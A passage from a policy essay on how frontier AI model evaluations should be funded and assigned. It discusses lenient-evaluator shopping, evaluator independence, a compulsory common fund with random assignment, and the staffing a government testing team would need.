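A larger market may improve the quality of tests, as Thurnherr and colleagues expect, if evaluators compete on rigour. But if developers can shop around, each newly licensed evaluator gives them another chance to pass. Connecticut's law adds to the incentive to look for a lenient one, because a good report can also help the company in court.

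Anthropic's plan tries to prevent developers from picking lenient evaluators. Government agencies could rate evaluators, for example on the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign the best ones to developers at random when the stakes are high.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of independent evaluators, and there are few. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers already hire. Even evaluators with no financial ties may share a developer's professional circle and its ideas about which risks matter.

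*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the same complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members have many ties to the AI industry through donors, foundations and former employees. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), finds gaps in the Forum's longer independence standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

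These are criticisms of the rules, and Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a finding that an evaluator softened. Better disclosure and waiting periods could close most of the gaps. Even with those changes, an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill may worry that it will lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. A legal right of access could fix that problem.

### A common fund for evaluations

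Kalkar and colleagues have a detailed plan for separating payment from control:

1. The law requires developers to pay fees into a common fund in advance, on a scale that reflects how much work their models need.
2. Evaluators bid for each job by submitting their written test plans.
3. A fund administrator, in which neither developers nor evaluators have a governing role, picks the evaluator. Skill and security come before price.
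4. The developer may object that an evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, but it may not choose a replacement.
5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes each stage. Nobody earns more for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

They would also stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, just as American law already stops financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. This would be difficult for large consulting firms, which often advise companies that might need an evaluation.

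The fees have to be compulsory, because an AI developer could stop adding money to a voluntary fund after a critical report. Meta created a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and put in $130 million to cover six years. Meta can't simply fire a board member, but the board still relies on the company to add more money to the trust.

One of the plan's models is the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the review of their products, but a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration, does the reviewing. Fees could pay for government testers of AI in the same way. If five frontier developers split IFP's $84 million budget for a fully equipped CAISSI equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. Congress would have to set the amount by law so that the agency did not have to please the companies to keep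 its income.

### Whether government could test every frontier model

Private assessors make the most sense when the government has too much work to do itself. Khan gives the example of cloud computing, where federal agencies rely on outside assessors because so many services need approval. There are only about five frontier developers, so government teams might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. They would also have easier access to the classified information that some tests require.

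Each developer releases many models, though. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, which makes about 30 releases a year for five companies. If each one needs tests for three threats, with 12 people on each threat for 20 working days, the work comes to:

30 × 3 × 12 × 20 = 21,600 working days

At 220 working days per person, that is about 98 people, or half the number IFP's larger budget would pay for. CAISSI's 2026 appropriation would pay for 28. The real need is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that releases are spread evenly through the year and leaves out the people who write new tests. However, many minor updates would need less testing, and a government that wants to do the work could still meet the need.

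One company might build a product on a frontier model to screen job applicants, while another uses the same model to tutor children, and each product can go wrong in its own way. There are far too many of these products for any government team to test. Licensed evaluators who know about hiring or education would be useful, and Kalkar and colleagues want the new laws to cover them more fully.

Relying on the government alone to evaluate frontier models is also a serious risk because, as Thurnherr and colleagues warn, a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding. CAISI has had three leaders in a year and has stopped publishing its research, so this is a practical concern. Federally funded research centres could provide a second opinion, but they also depend on government contracts.

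As a modest safeguard, one private evaluator could test each major model alongside the government team. The common fund would pay the evaluator, which would have a legal right to the same access as the government team. A public body would assign the evaluator at random, and the evaluator would publish its conclusions without approval from the developer or the White House. With about five developers, even a small pool of evaluators might be enough.
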